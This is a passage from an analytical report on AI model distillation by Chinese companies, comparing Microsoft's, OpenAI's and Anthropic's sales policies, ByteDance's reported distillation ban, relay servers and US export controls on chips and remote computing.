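On mathematics problems, students trained on these altered answers did considerably worse than students trained on ordinary answers from a similarly accurate teacher. However, a higher λ also makes the teacher less accurate, and the provider must run the stand-in models for every token, which takes some extra computation.

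*DOGe* (2025) avoids that extra work by retraining only the teacher's final layer, which turns its internal calculations into token probabilities. The teacher performed as well as before, but student models trained on its outputs did far worse.

These results probably overstate the protection, because Allouah and colleagues found such defences weaker against a student model that gives more weight to the most useful answers. A real distiller could also filter out wrong answers or mix in text from other models.

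Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making the product worse for legitimate customers. It could apply them only to suspicious accounts, which would spare most users. But in the example of 10,000 customers, the provider would give altered answers to about 100 honest customers to hinder 18 distillers. If the changes made the model noticeably less accurate, those customers might never find out why.

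Applying a defence to everyone avoids singling out innocent customers, but any loss of quality then affects all of them, including those who have permission to fine-tune models on the answers. OpenAI could build some defences, such as the one in *DOGe*, into the model it gives Microsoft. But on Azure, Microsoft runs the software that picks each token, so it would have to agree to any defence that works at that stage.

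## What does selling only to established companies achieve?

Selling only to companies lets Microsoft identify its customers, hold them to a contract and cut them off. It offers much less protection against distillation, because these companies include those best equipped to train rival models, and monitoring can miss a company that distils under its own name.

### How the rule began

On 17 October 2024, Microsoft emailed developers in mainland China to say that individuals would lose access to Azure OpenAI Service in four days. Companies could keep using it, according to Liu's *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China*. Microsoft gave "local regulatory requirements" as the reason in the email, which Feng quotes in *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China*.

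Restricting sales to established companies closed the last legitimate route for individuals in China, since OpenAI had blocked its own API there in July. The change also seems to have come as a surprise. When OpenAI announced its block in June, Microsoft's sales team gave assurances that Azure would face no regulatory obstacles, one developer told Liu.

By Microsoft's own account, the company-only rule was not meant to prevent distillation. It may still hinder some distillers, but Microsoft could drop it if Chinese regulation changed. The timing doesn't suggest a hidden anti-distillation motive either. Ten months earlier, The Verge had reported that ByteDance was using GPT's output to develop its own model, and excluding individuals would have been an odd response, since ByteDance is a company.

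It is also unclear how much the word "established" restricts sales. Bloomberg's source used it, but Microsoft referred only to "enterprise customers" in its email. Microsoft has not published a minimum age or size, so a newly registered company might qualify.

### What Microsoft gains from dealing with companies

With a customer like Meituan, Microsoft knows from the start whose account it is, because a company has a registration record, an address and owners. Anthropic, by contrast, had to work out who was behind the fraudulent accounts it found.

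Microsoft can also enforce its contract terms more easily against a company than against someone using a false name, because a company has assets and a reputation to lose. But Microsoft would still need evidence of a breach, and it may not want to sue one of its biggest customers.

Suspension also hurts a company more than a person with a throwaway account, who can open another the same day. Registering a company takes more time and money, so thousands of corporate accounts would be hard to replace. However, a distiller might need only one shell company, or a relay service that resells access.

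Selling only to established companies probably does more to prevent harmful use than to prevent distillation, because it stops a lone criminal from getting their own account. But that criminal could still use GPT through a company's app if the app is open to anyone.

### What Microsoft checks before it sells

Microsoft's checks used to be stricter. In early 2023, applicants had to tick 25 items on a form and supply a company website and email address, according to Visual Studio Magazine (2023). Microsoft rejected applications from Gmail or Hotmail addresses. Under a 2024 version of Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, customers could use the models only for purposes they had selected on a registration form.

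Most customers no longer have to register. Microsoft now says all Azure customers are eligible for the models it sells, unless a service indicates otherwise. They need to fill in a form only if they want to use a restricted-access model, turn off filters or change the abuse monitoring. The company-only rule in China would be an exception to this policy.

Outside that exception, the entry requirement is low. Microsoft's *Azure in China checklist* describes global Azure as open to "any organization". The separate cloud that 21Vianet runs, which does not offer OpenAI's models, has the stricter requirement of a legal entity in China.

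A website and a company email address help to show that an organisation exists, but not who ultimately owns it, whether it trains AI models, which of its teams will receive the answers or what those teams will do with them. Microsoft learns more from a declared purpose, but the company can later decide to use the answers for something else.

Microsoft may know far more about its biggest customers. The teams that manage ByteDance's account could ask detailed questions that appear in no public document, but it is unknown whether they ask them.

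### The buyers best able to use the answers

Selling only to established companies keeps out the people least able to use a training set, which is the main objection to relying on this rule. Training a competitive model takes researchers and a great deal of computing power as well as answers to learn from. Few individuals have the researchers or the computing power, but the four significant buyers that Ford and Hawkins name all train their own models. Microsoft also gives higher usage limits to customers with enterprise agreements and considers payment history when it raises limits automatically, so a large customer that pays reliably can collect answers faster.

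Some critics object to who the buyer is, regardless of how it uses the models. John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on the CCP, said in November 2026 that ByteDance "works hand-in-hand with the Chinese Communist Party". Checking that ByteDance is an established company does not address that objection.

The best evidence for the objection comes from internal ByteDance documents that Alex Heath of The Verge obtained and described in *ByteDance is secretly using OpenAI's tech to build a competitor* (2023). The documents showed that ByteDance had relied on OpenAI's API in nearly every phase of developing its own language model, including training and evaluation. Employees discussed how to "whitewash" the evidence, and they regularly reached their API access limit.

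ByteDance disputed that it had broken the rules, but a spokesperson admitted to Heath that the company had used GPT-generated data to label training examples early in the project. She said it had removed this data from its training set around the middle of 2023. She also pointed out that Microsoft had licensed ByteDance to use GPT.

OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account while it investigated, though it described the company's use of its API as "minimal". Fudzilla reported that most of ByteDance's use went through Azure, so OpenAI may have been describing only its own, much smaller share of the traffic. That would be consistent with employees reaching their limits. OpenAI never published the results of its investigation, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *张一鸣亲自拍板：字节大模型绝不蒸馏* (2026) ("Zhang Yiming decides: ByteDance's models will never distil").

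Microsoft responded that all customers had to apply for access and that it had processes to detect misuse. ByteDance had therefore passed a stricter check than most customers face today. Microsoft did not announce a suspension, and three months later TikTok was reportedly still a major buyer of OpenAI's models on Azure. If the threat of losing access is meant to deter large customers, this episode probably weakened it.

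### How far the replies go

Much of the Chinese buyers' spending on Azure reportedly supports their business abroad. If a company uses GPT to answer shoppers' questions in Brazil, its main purpose there is not to train a Chinese model, but it can still save the answers. In 2023 ByteDance's spokesperson said that GPT powered products outside China while Doubao ran on ByteDance's own model. In the same statement she admitted the earlier use of GPT data, so a company can use GPT in its products abroad and also use GPT data to develop its own model.

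Ant Group replied that its core products do not rely on external models. This also leaves open whether Ant used GPT's answers to train its own model, because a product could run entirely on a model trained that way. Nothing public suggests that Ant did so.

ByteDance has a more direct answer. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, has reportedly forbidden the company's AI researchers to distil rivals' models at all.

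### ByteDance's ban on distillation

The Information broke the news of the ban in August 2026, reporting what Zhang had told Seed, ByteDance's AI research team, at a meeting in July. The fullest English account, Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern*, summarises an article by the journalist Luo Yihang, who relied on anonymous people familiar with ByteDance's discussions. Some parts of the story are better supported than others.

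| When | What reportedly happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | ByteDance introduces checks on the use of GPT's API and bars GPT's text from its training data | ByteDance said in 2023 that it had adopted safeguards that April; the details come from Luo's sources |
| Around mid-2023 | It removes GPT-generated data from its training set | ByteDance's spokesperson, in December 2023 |
| January 2025 to July 2026 | Researchers argue for distillation in three separate debates, and top management refuses each time | Luo's sources only |
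| July 2026 | Zhang tells Seed not to distil rivals' models | Two employees at the meeting and other company insiders, through separate news outlets |
| After the meeting | Seed explicitly bans distilling open-weight models, which anyone may download, and traces suspected cases | Insiders, through two Chinese outlets |

The 2023 date is credible because ByteDance mentioned it long before the ban became news. Caixin's *ByteDance Rebuts Claims It Violated OpenAI Terms of Use* (2023) reported that ByteDance said it had introduced safeguards in April 2023. According to Pekingnology, ByteDance later tested how similar its models' answers were to GPT's, partly to find out whether annotators had secretly used GPT for their work.

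But the rule did not work immediately. ByteDance said GPT-generated text stayed in its training data until around the middle of the year. Heath was told in December that employees were still using GPT to evaluate the model behind Doubao, in breach of Microsoft's and OpenAI's terms. ByteDance therefore had a policy early on, but the conduct it was meant to prevent continued.

In the later debates, supporters of distillation wanted to catch up with DeepSeek's reasoning models and make up for the advanced American chips that ByteDance could not buy. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, some researchers suggested distilling only open-weight models as a compromise. ByteDance could run these on its own servers without fake accounts and with less legal risk. Zhang refused. "We can accept being temporarily behind, but do not distill," he told the team several times, according to Pekingnology.

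The ban may be narrower than it appeared in headlines. TechNode (2026) noted that The Information had described a statement to one team, not a companywide ban on every form of distillation. Seed may still train its models on the outputs of ByteDance's other models. It is unclear whether the ban stops researchers from using GPT to grade a model's answers, the use that reportedly continued in 2023.

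### Why ByteDance imposed the ban

Accounts of Zhang's motive conflict. People close to the company told The Information that one reason was ByteDance's history with the US government over TikTok. Luo's sources said TikTok's future carried "almost zero" weight. At a staff meeting on 6 August, ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, also rejected the idea of outside pressure. He said the company wanted its researchers to build strong technical foundations, according to Huxiu.

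Huxiu argues that the ban's breadth supports Liang. Zhang also forbade distilling Kimi K3 on ByteDance's own servers, even though that would have broken no American company's terms and would hardly have provoked Washington. This is a reasonable argument that fear of Washington was not the only motive, though a blanket ban is also easier to enforce than one with exceptions.

ByteDance's motive affects how long the ban might last. If the company adopted it to protect TikTok, it might relax the ban once the political pressure eased. If the ban reflects Zhang's view of how to do research, it depends heavily on his patience. At the same meeting, Liang admitted that ByteDance's language models had fallen further behind the leading foreign ones. A company willing to accept this is more likely to be serious about the ban, but the growing gap also gives its researchers more reason to ask for an exception.

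### Can outsiders verify it?

For now, nobody outside ByteDance can confirm that its researchers follow the ban. Bianews' *张一鸣：字节不会依赖人工智能蒸馏技术* (2026) ("Zhang Yiming: ByteDance will not rely on AI distillation") cites unnamed analysts who made this point, and adds that neither Zhang nor the company had explained how the ban would be enforced. The Paper's *大模型竞争白热化，张一鸣喊话：字节跳动“拒绝蒸馏”，不用别人输出换榜单排名*, citing company insiders, says ByteDance uses API checks but does not explain how they work.

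ByteDance is better able to make such checks because it can compare its employees' requests to GPT with the text in its training sets, while Microsoft has at most the requests.

Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*, pointed out that Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers of distillation but not ByteDance. This is some evidence in ByteDance's favour, but it is little evidence of how ByteDance uses GPT on Azure, because Anthropic sees only the traffic to its own models.

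Testing ByteDance's models from outside wouldn't settle the matter either. In May 2026, when developers asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in Chinese what model it was, it said it was Alibaba's Qwen, Huxiu reported. This was probably because Anthropic's training data included web pages containing AI-written text. A ByteDance model could call itself ChatGPT for an equally innocent reason.

### What stricter screening would involve

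Exporters of sensitive equipment also have to worry about what happens after a sale. For some controlled exports, the United States uses a form called BIS-711, the Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser. If an American company wanted to sell a controlled machine tool abroad, the procedure could run as follows:

1. **Identify the parties.** The purchaser and the final recipient give their names and describe their business.
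2. **State the use.** They say whether the recipient will use the machine itself, build it into something else or resell it.
3. **Sign.** Both certify that the statement is true, and a false one could cost them future access to American goods.
4. **Inspect.** After delivery, US officials may visit to see whether the machine is where it should be and doing what the buyer said it would.

Microsoft's ordinary checks cover part of the first step. Registration for restricted services resembles the second and third steps, but Microsoft doesn't document any equivalent of the inspection.

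Microsoft could check how its largest customers use GPT's answers. For example, it could ask ByteDance to list the teams that use GPT and to certify each year that none of the answers had reached Seed's training data. An independent auditor could then compare a sample of that data with ByteDance's records of GPT's answers. ByteDance's ban on training with those answers would then be a commitment to Microsoft, with consequences for breaking it, as well as an instruction to employees.

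An audit of text would be less reliable than the inspection of a machine, because the auditor would see only the data that ByteDance chose to show, whereas a factory can't easily hide or copy a large machine tool. ByteDance might also refuse to let an American supplier's auditor see its most valuable research. But Microsoft could stop serving a customer that refused, which would give it more leverage than an exporter whose machine has already left the country.

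## Does refusing to sell to Chinese companies work better?

Refusing to sell makes it harder for Chinese companies to collect a model's answers, but it doesn't stop them. Some reportedly kept using Claude after Anthropic banned them, and no provider has published figures showing how much refusal reduces what they collect. One important advantage over selling with Microsoft's controls is that the provider only has to find out who a customer is, not prove what the customer did with the answers. But refusal also turns away customers who have done nothing wrong.

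### What each developer's policy says

OpenAI decides who may use its API by location. Its *Supported countries and territories* lists the places where customers may use the API, and China is not among them. OpenAI publishes no separate list of excluded countries, so any place not listed is unsupported. Customers who use the API or offer access to it in an unsupported place may lose their accounts. OpenAI also warns, in *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, that even people who signed up in a supported country may have trouble logging in while travelling in an unsupported one.

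Anthropic's products are unavailable in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused to sell to companies under Chinese control wherever they operate, as it explains in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*.

Google told the Financial Times that its AI services are available in Hong Kong and Singapore and that its terms forbid distillation, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*. Google added that restrictions by location are not enough because sophisticated users can get around them. Its reported statement includes no ban on Chinese-owned customers.

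### Location and ownership

Anthropic's rule used to resemble OpenAI's. Anthropic's 2024 commercial terms allowed customers and their users to use its services only in supported countries. A ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore could have met that condition. Anthropic says Chinese companies kept using its services through such subsidiaries, and it changed the rule to exclude them. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China in this way.

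Anthropic's new rule covers any organisation whose ownership subjects it to control from a place it does not serve. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, "directly or indirectly", by companies headquartered in such places. ByteDance's foreign investors do not exempt its subsidiaries, because the rule depends on where the owner has its headquarters, not on the nationality of its shareholders.

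Indirect ownership can be hard to calculate. Suppose a company in Beijing owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of an app maker in Jakarta. Multiplying the stakes gives the Beijing company 36% of the app maker, below the 50% threshold. But it has a majority at each step, so it can probably control the app maker. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether it multiplies stakes or looks for a majority at each step. The wider test of control would probably cover this case anyway, so a company can't be sure of access just because its Chinese owners hold less than half.

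The table applies the published rules to five imaginary customers and compares them with Microsoft's reported practice.

| Customer | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft, for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese technology company's head office in Beijing | No | No | Yes |
| The same company's subsidiary in Singapore | In some cases | No | Probably |
| An American bank's staff in Hong Kong | No, as of 2024 | No | Yes, if eligible |
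| A Singapore start-up with a 30% Chinese shareholder | Yes | Yes, unless the shareholder controls it | Yes |
| A freelance programmer in Shanghai | No | No | No |

A location rule is easier to apply than an ownership rule, because a provider can often tell roughly where a connection comes from, whereas checking ownership requires company records that may be incomplete or out of date. But an ownership rule more closely matches Anthropic's concerns. Anthropic argues that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if they move an office abroad. It also fears that subsidiaries could distil its models or use them to build services for the Chinese military.

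### Why OpenAI can refuse China and still sell to Tencent

In July 2026, OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they were supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon has put all three parent companies on a list of firms it accuses of links to China's military. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* that the sales were legal because American restrictions applied to particular companies and places, and did not cover these subsidiaries.

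These sales are consistent with OpenAI's policy. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026), OpenAI said it blocks direct access from mainland China but lets certain Chinese-owned companies elsewhere use its models where it can enforce safeguards and monitor for misuse. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," it added. The common claim that OpenAI refuses to sell "to Chinese companies" is therefore wrong if it includes their foreign subsidiaries.

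OpenAI's policy is also closer to Microsoft's than it first appears. Tencent reportedly buys OpenAI's models through Azure, and its Singapore subsidiary was buying from OpenAI directly. The main difference is that Microsoft also accepts customers based in China. OpenAI can still reasonably complain about Microsoft's sales, because it can examine traffic on its own API but not on Azure.

A location rule is weak because a subsidiary in Singapore can save a million answers and send them to its parent company in China. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* (2026) notes that such a subsidiary operates under Singaporean law. This may make a contract easier to enforce, but OpenAI would still have to discover the breach.

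In June, OpenAI suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba, one of the three groups, because it suspected distillation, and it reported the matter to the US government. It disclosed this only after the Financial Times contacted it, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. OpenAI has not said how many answers the users collected before losing access.

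Anthropic had banned Alibaba altogether, yet it told Congress the same month that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. According to Carlini in *Anthropic plugs the gaps in access to Claude to stop Beijing*, Alibaba rejected the accusation, but the other Il Sole 24 Ore article said it had not commented. If both American companies are right, Alibaba's affiliates got answers from both a provider that sold to them and one that refused. Without a figure from OpenAI, we can't tell which policy let more through.

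### How Ant and ByteDance staff reached Claude

The Financial Times reported on 2 July 2026 that Chinese companies were getting around Anthropic's ban. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Ant Group had given employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance did not provide access itself, but this year it began letting engineers expense personal Claude subscriptions, according to five employees cited in OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*.

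These practices break Anthropic's terms but not American or Chinese law, according to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026). The ownership rule was meant to prevent the kind of use reported at Ant, so the failure was in enforcing it.

Some companies also reached Claude through foreign subsidiaries that used cloud services, including Azure. Microsoft does not offer Claude to customers in China, but a subsidiary elsewhere may look like any other local business. Anthropic's ownership rule therefore depends partly on how well cloud providers check who owns their customers. The checks Microsoft documents for most Azure customers would not identify a customer's owners.

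The ban still had some effect. ByteDance stopped using Claude on its own infrastructure after Anthropic restricted access, and reportedly said it would rely on domestic models, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance cuts use of Claude after Anthropic blocks China access*. Paying for engineers' personal subscriptions is a poor substitute for a company-wide service, and probably gives ByteDance less access overall. But it also makes the ban harder for Anthropic to enforce, because the customer on record is a person instead of ByteDance.

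Anthropic responded by monitoring accounts more closely for signs of use from China and acting against relay services that resell access to Claude. It reportedly also asks the holders of some flagged accounts for identity documents. According to the Free Press Journal, the company told the Financial Times that it works with partners to find and ban violators. It described itself as the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies, including their foreign subsidiaries.

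Enforcement also caused a dispute. Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, after reports that it contained hidden code that could flag users in China or linked to a Chinese AI laboratory. Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar described the code as an experiment from March aimed partly at account abuse, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*. Alibaba's ban may have helped Anthropic keep its product away from a company it refuses to serve, but undisclosed checks could worry legitimate customers, who let the tool work on their private code.

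### How many relay servers there are

The best measurement of relay services comes from the security company Team Cymru, which published a study in September 2026. Some coverage of it refers to about 10,800 servers and some to 80,000. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, gives both figures, which come from different stages of the research:

- **10,867** is the number of relay servers that the researchers confirmed from eight days of scanning data. Reports of "over 10,800" servers, or about 10,000, as in Cimpanu (2026), in *Team Cymru unmasks shady Chinese proxy network*, are rounded versions of this number.
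- **More than 80,000** is the later total, after the count had grown.

The researchers may have found more servers that already existed, so the increase doesn't show that the market grew more than sevenfold in a few weeks. Both figures are counts of servers rather than businesses or users, and one business may run many servers, while one server may have a single user or hundreds.

The traffic figures give a better idea of how much people use the relays, but they cover only small samples. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong sent about 14 terabytes of data to one group of 304 servers in the United States and received more than 7 terabytes. These servers were less than 3% of the first count. Multiplying their traffic would not give a reliable estimate of the whole market, because the researchers did not choose them at random.

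Seventeen relays sent data directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading about 1.4. Team Cymru could not read the requests or answers, so it could not tell whether anyone was distilling Claude. The heavy uploading could come from large-scale automated use or from ordinary programming, in which a tool sends a model a lot of existing code and gets back a short change.

The download figure gives a rough upper limit on the text these relays collected. English text takes about four bytes per token, so 1.4 gigabytes of uncompressed data would hold at most 350 million tokens, about 8% of the text in R1's training set. Compression could raise the limit, and other relays may have carried far more text, but these seventeen alone do not look like a major source of training data.

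Most relay customers may have no interest in training a model. Lawfare lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among them, and says they pay as much as 70% to 90% less than official prices. But some relay operators sell records of customers' requests and the models' answers to Chinese model developers, so a student who only wants help with an essay can supply training data without knowing it.

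### The case for monitored sales

The best argument for selling is that the provider knows who its customers are. When OpenAI suspected distillation by Alibaba's affiliates, it could suspend them and tell the government whom it had suspended. A provider that refuses to sell still receives some requests from Chinese companies under other people's names. It must first work out who is behind them, as Anthropic had to do with the accounts alleged to be Alibaba's.

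Stored records are also more useful when the provider knows the customer, because it can ask the customer to explain anything suspicious. A relay's traffic mixes requests from many users. But this advantage is limited on Azure, because Microsoft may have no record of the text.

Supporters of selling can also argue that the money ByteDance and other buyers pay Microsoft would otherwise help Chinese AI companies grow. The money less clearly helps OpenAI, which no longer appears to get a direct share of Microsoft's sales.

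Monitored sales can also serve multinational companies better. A German manufacturer may want the same AI tools for its engineers in Munich and Shanghai, and a Chinese retailer may need a chatbot for shoppers in Brazil. Neither use is suspicious in itself, but under a strict refusal, the manufacturer's Chinese staff and the retailer's Brazilian business would have to use other AI tools.

Opponents of refusal argue that it mostly moves demand elsewhere. The LessWrong forum post *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?* calls the relay market the natural result of bans on China. On this view, American companies lose revenue and the ability to identify users, while Chinese developers can still buy the models' answers.

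This is a strong argument against refusal in general, but a weaker one for Microsoft's arrangement. Microsoft sells only to companies, so the students and hobbyists who use relays could not become its customers, and many would not want to pay official prices either. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) reports that relays also sell access to ChatGPT, so Microsoft's legal sales of OpenAI's models to companies in China have not removed the demand.

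Evidence is mixed on whether refusing to sell pushes customers towards Chinese models. ByteDance's reported switch from Claude to domestic models fits the claim, as does the publicity Chinese developers gained in June 2026, when some American models became unavailable abroad. Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Knowledge Atlas, presented its openly available models as a safer choice, and its shares rose more than 30% in a day, according to Fortune. But Z.ai had also just released a new model, which could explain much of the rise.

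Relays also compete with Chinese models. According to the LessWrong post, the most reputable relays sold Claude Opus 4.8 for $7.50 per million output tokens, while Z.ai charged $4.20 for its GLM-5.2. The author thought these prices made it hard for GLM-5.2 to compete. If many users choose a relay over a Chinese model, refusing to sell to Chinese companies gives Chinese developers fewer new customers than critics of the policy suggest.

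### The case for refusal

Refusing to sell to Chinese companies gives a provider a clear reason to close an account. To act against distillation by a customer like ByteDance, Microsoft needs some reason to think the customer has broken a contract whose key phrases are open to dispute. Anthropic only needs to show that a Chinese company controls the account. It can close the account on the first day, before the customer has collected a training set, without having to distinguish distillation from a tutoring app's ordinary traffic.

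Refusing to sell also makes it harder to collect answers in bulk. A large Azure customer can get high usage limits, a reliable service and technical support under its own name. A company that Anthropic refuses has to use accounts it may lose at any time, and running many of them creates the patterns that have exposed past campaigns. It can still succeed, as Anthropic's figures for Alibaba suggest, but only with more time and effort.

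A company that buys openly from Microsoft for its products could still use a relay for work it wants to hide. Refusing to sell removes the easiest source of model answers, so it would leave distillers with more text than before only if it caused a large increase in hidden use.

Supporters of refusal think this reduction matters because computing power is scarce in China. CNAS argues that export controls on chips have left Chinese developers with a large and growing shortage, and describes distillation as one of three ways they try to overcome it. The others are industrial espionage and getting more computing power through smuggled chips, foreign data centres or domestic production. If the United States restricts chips but sells unlimited access to model answers, it may lose some of the benefit of those restrictions.

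Refusing to sell can also deny competitors help that no distillation monitor would look for. ByteDance's engineers, for example, could use GPT to write or debug the software that trains Doubao. This may be legitimate use, since they need not train on GPT's answers, but it would still speed up a competitor's work. Carlini argues similarly that restricting Claude Code slows rivals because it helps developers build new models.

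In June 2026, American models held the top six places in a coding index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and Chinese developers were still seeking them out, according to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026). By late July, Z.ai and Moonshot had released models that rivalled American ones, according to The Business Times' *Silicon Valley divided over restricting Chinese AI as China closes gap* (2026). Refusing to sell a model therefore achieves little unless that model is clearly better than those Chinese companies can download.

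Chris McGuire, a technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations and a former Biden administration official, argues that companies based in China should not be able to use the most advanced models, whichever country they access them from. This restriction would end the Singapore sales but could leave older models available, which would reduce the harm to ordinary businesses.

The main objection to refusing sales is that determined users still gain access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, weapons development and distillation. Although Anthropic refuses to sell in China, some users were Chinese military researchers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*.

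But the same Anthropic report contains some evidence for tighter access. Only one case of misuse, a distillation case, involved Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. American restrictions had limited who could use some of these models, which may explain why they hardly appear. Other explanations are possible. Fewer users also means fewer chances for misuse, and the report covers only notable cases that Anthropic caught.

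Enforcement could also improve. Dagher, Xiao and Feldman describe resellers who advertise openly and take payment in yuan, including about six in one Beijing office building. They argue that the US government already has tools to act against such resellers. Resellers can't hide completely because they need to attract customers, but closing one does little if its customers can easily find another.

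### What refusal costs

Refusing to sell to Chinese companies can also limit access for companies with no Chinese owner. The American bank JPMorgan removed Claude from the AI tools approved for its Hong Kong employees after reviewing the terms of use, and Goldman Sachs, also American, reportedly did something similar, according to Digital Today. Nobody has suggested that either bank's Hong Kong staff were distilling Claude.

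These banks lost access because of where their staff work, not who owns them. Anthropic could make an exception for foreign-owned companies in Hong Kong and still refuse Ant Group everywhere, but it would then have to trust those companies to keep other people off their accounts. For now, Microsoft can offer OpenAI's models through Azure to eligible customers in Hong Kong, which gives it an advantage with any bank that wants one AI supplier for all its offices.

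Anthropic also gives up revenue, and an executive discussed the effect on sales with the Financial Times when the company introduced the ownership rule. Ordinary customers may have to prove their identity or explain who owns them, and some will lose access by mistake. These drawbacks are easier to justify if refusal greatly reduces distillation than if it only moves the same requests to relays.

### What evidence would decide between them

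Neither side has shown how much output distillers would collect under the other policy. The table lists the four questions that matter most and what their answers would mean.

| Question | Result that favours monitored sales | Result that favours refusal | Who could investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much output do distillers collect? | Refused companies get about as much through hidden accounts as they would openly | They get far less | Anthropic and OpenAI |
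| What do known customers do with the answers? | Audits find almost none in training data | Audits find large amounts | Microsoft, with its customers' cooperation |
| Would relay users switch to legal access? | Relay use falls when legal access becomes available | It hardly changes, because relays are cheaper | Researchers who track relays |
| How much does ordinary use help rival developers? | Their engineers work almost as well with Chinese models | They work noticeably more slowly | Researchers who run trials with programmers |

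Two past policy changes could help answer this question. Anthropic could compare its traffic from Chinese-controlled companies before its September 2025 ban with the hidden traffic it traced to the same companies afterwards. If most of the traffic reappeared, the ban achieved little. Researchers could also check whether relay use jumped after Microsoft stopped serving individuals in mainland China in October 2024.

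OpenAI may have the most useful case, because it sold to Alibaba's affiliates until it suspended them in June 2026. It should know how much output they bought openly, and it could look for hidden accounts linked to Alibaba before and after the suspension. A large rise in hidden use would support the argument that refusing to sell only moves demand to hidden accounts. A small rise would be harder to interpret, since Alibaba might have stopped, switched to another provider or become better at avoiding detection.

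## What do US and Chinese rules require of such sales?

No published US rule clearly requires Microsoft to get a licence before it sells a Chinese company access to OpenAI's models. US rules do require a licence to ship advanced chips to the same company and, since 19 November 2026, to supply an overseas data centre that rents the company large amounts of computing power. It is unclear whether the data-centre rule also covers hosted models. Chinese law puts most of its duties on the buyer, and they depend on who will use the model and whose data the buyer sends abroad.

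### Which kinds of access need a US licence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US controls on exports of commercial technology that could also have military uses. It has very different rules for four things that a Chinese company might want from an American one.

| What the Chinese company gets | Does the supplier need a licence? | What the November 2026 rule changed |
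|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Yes, even if they go to a subsidiary outside China | Added licences for shipments to five more countries |
| Model weights | No requirement specific to weights | Formally removed one that BIS had never enforced |
| Rented chips in an overseas data centre | Yes, above a certain amount of computing power | Created the requirement |
| Answers from a hosted model | No, under BIS's traditional position | Unclear |

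BIS can approve licence applications for chips, so the licence requirement isn't a complete ban. In January 2026, it began reviewing applications for certain chips for China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS restricted exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the framework. In November 2026 BIS formally repealed most of it, including the export classification for weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Other controls can still apply to exports of weights, for example if the recipient is on the Commerce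 Department's Entity List of restricted organisations, as the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) is.

The reported ban on hosting GPT in China therefore seems to come more from Microsoft's contract with OpenAI than from American law. Chip controls support the ban indirectly, because a data centre in Shanghai would need a lot of advanced chips to serve a frontier model to many customers, and anyone shipping American ones there would need a licence.

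The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS similarly held that no export occurred when foreigners remotely used a program that a company ran on an American server, provided that they couldn't download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

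An Azure customer that uses GPT appears to meet those conditions, because it receives only text. An answer that contained controlled technical information might be an exception. The old opinions apply less clearly to Azure's servers in Singapore than they would to servers in Virginia, because Microsoft must first send the weights abroad. But Microsoft sends them to its own data centre, and the customer doesn't receive a copy when it later uses the model.

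### The new rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies could get around the chip controls by renting the same chips in other countries. In a report on China's AI industry, the House Select Committee on the CCP listed dependence on foreign cloud computing among China's weaknesses and complained that the United States had not fully exploited them. BIS acted against such rentals in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect before the public had commented.

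A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will give companies headquartered in China "significant" computing power. The same applies to Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. BIS will review applications case by case. It sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which for a single chip is:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number processed

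Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold equals about 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips of similar power, nearly three times the threshold, so the rule would cover a training run of that size if DeepSeek rented the chips abroad.

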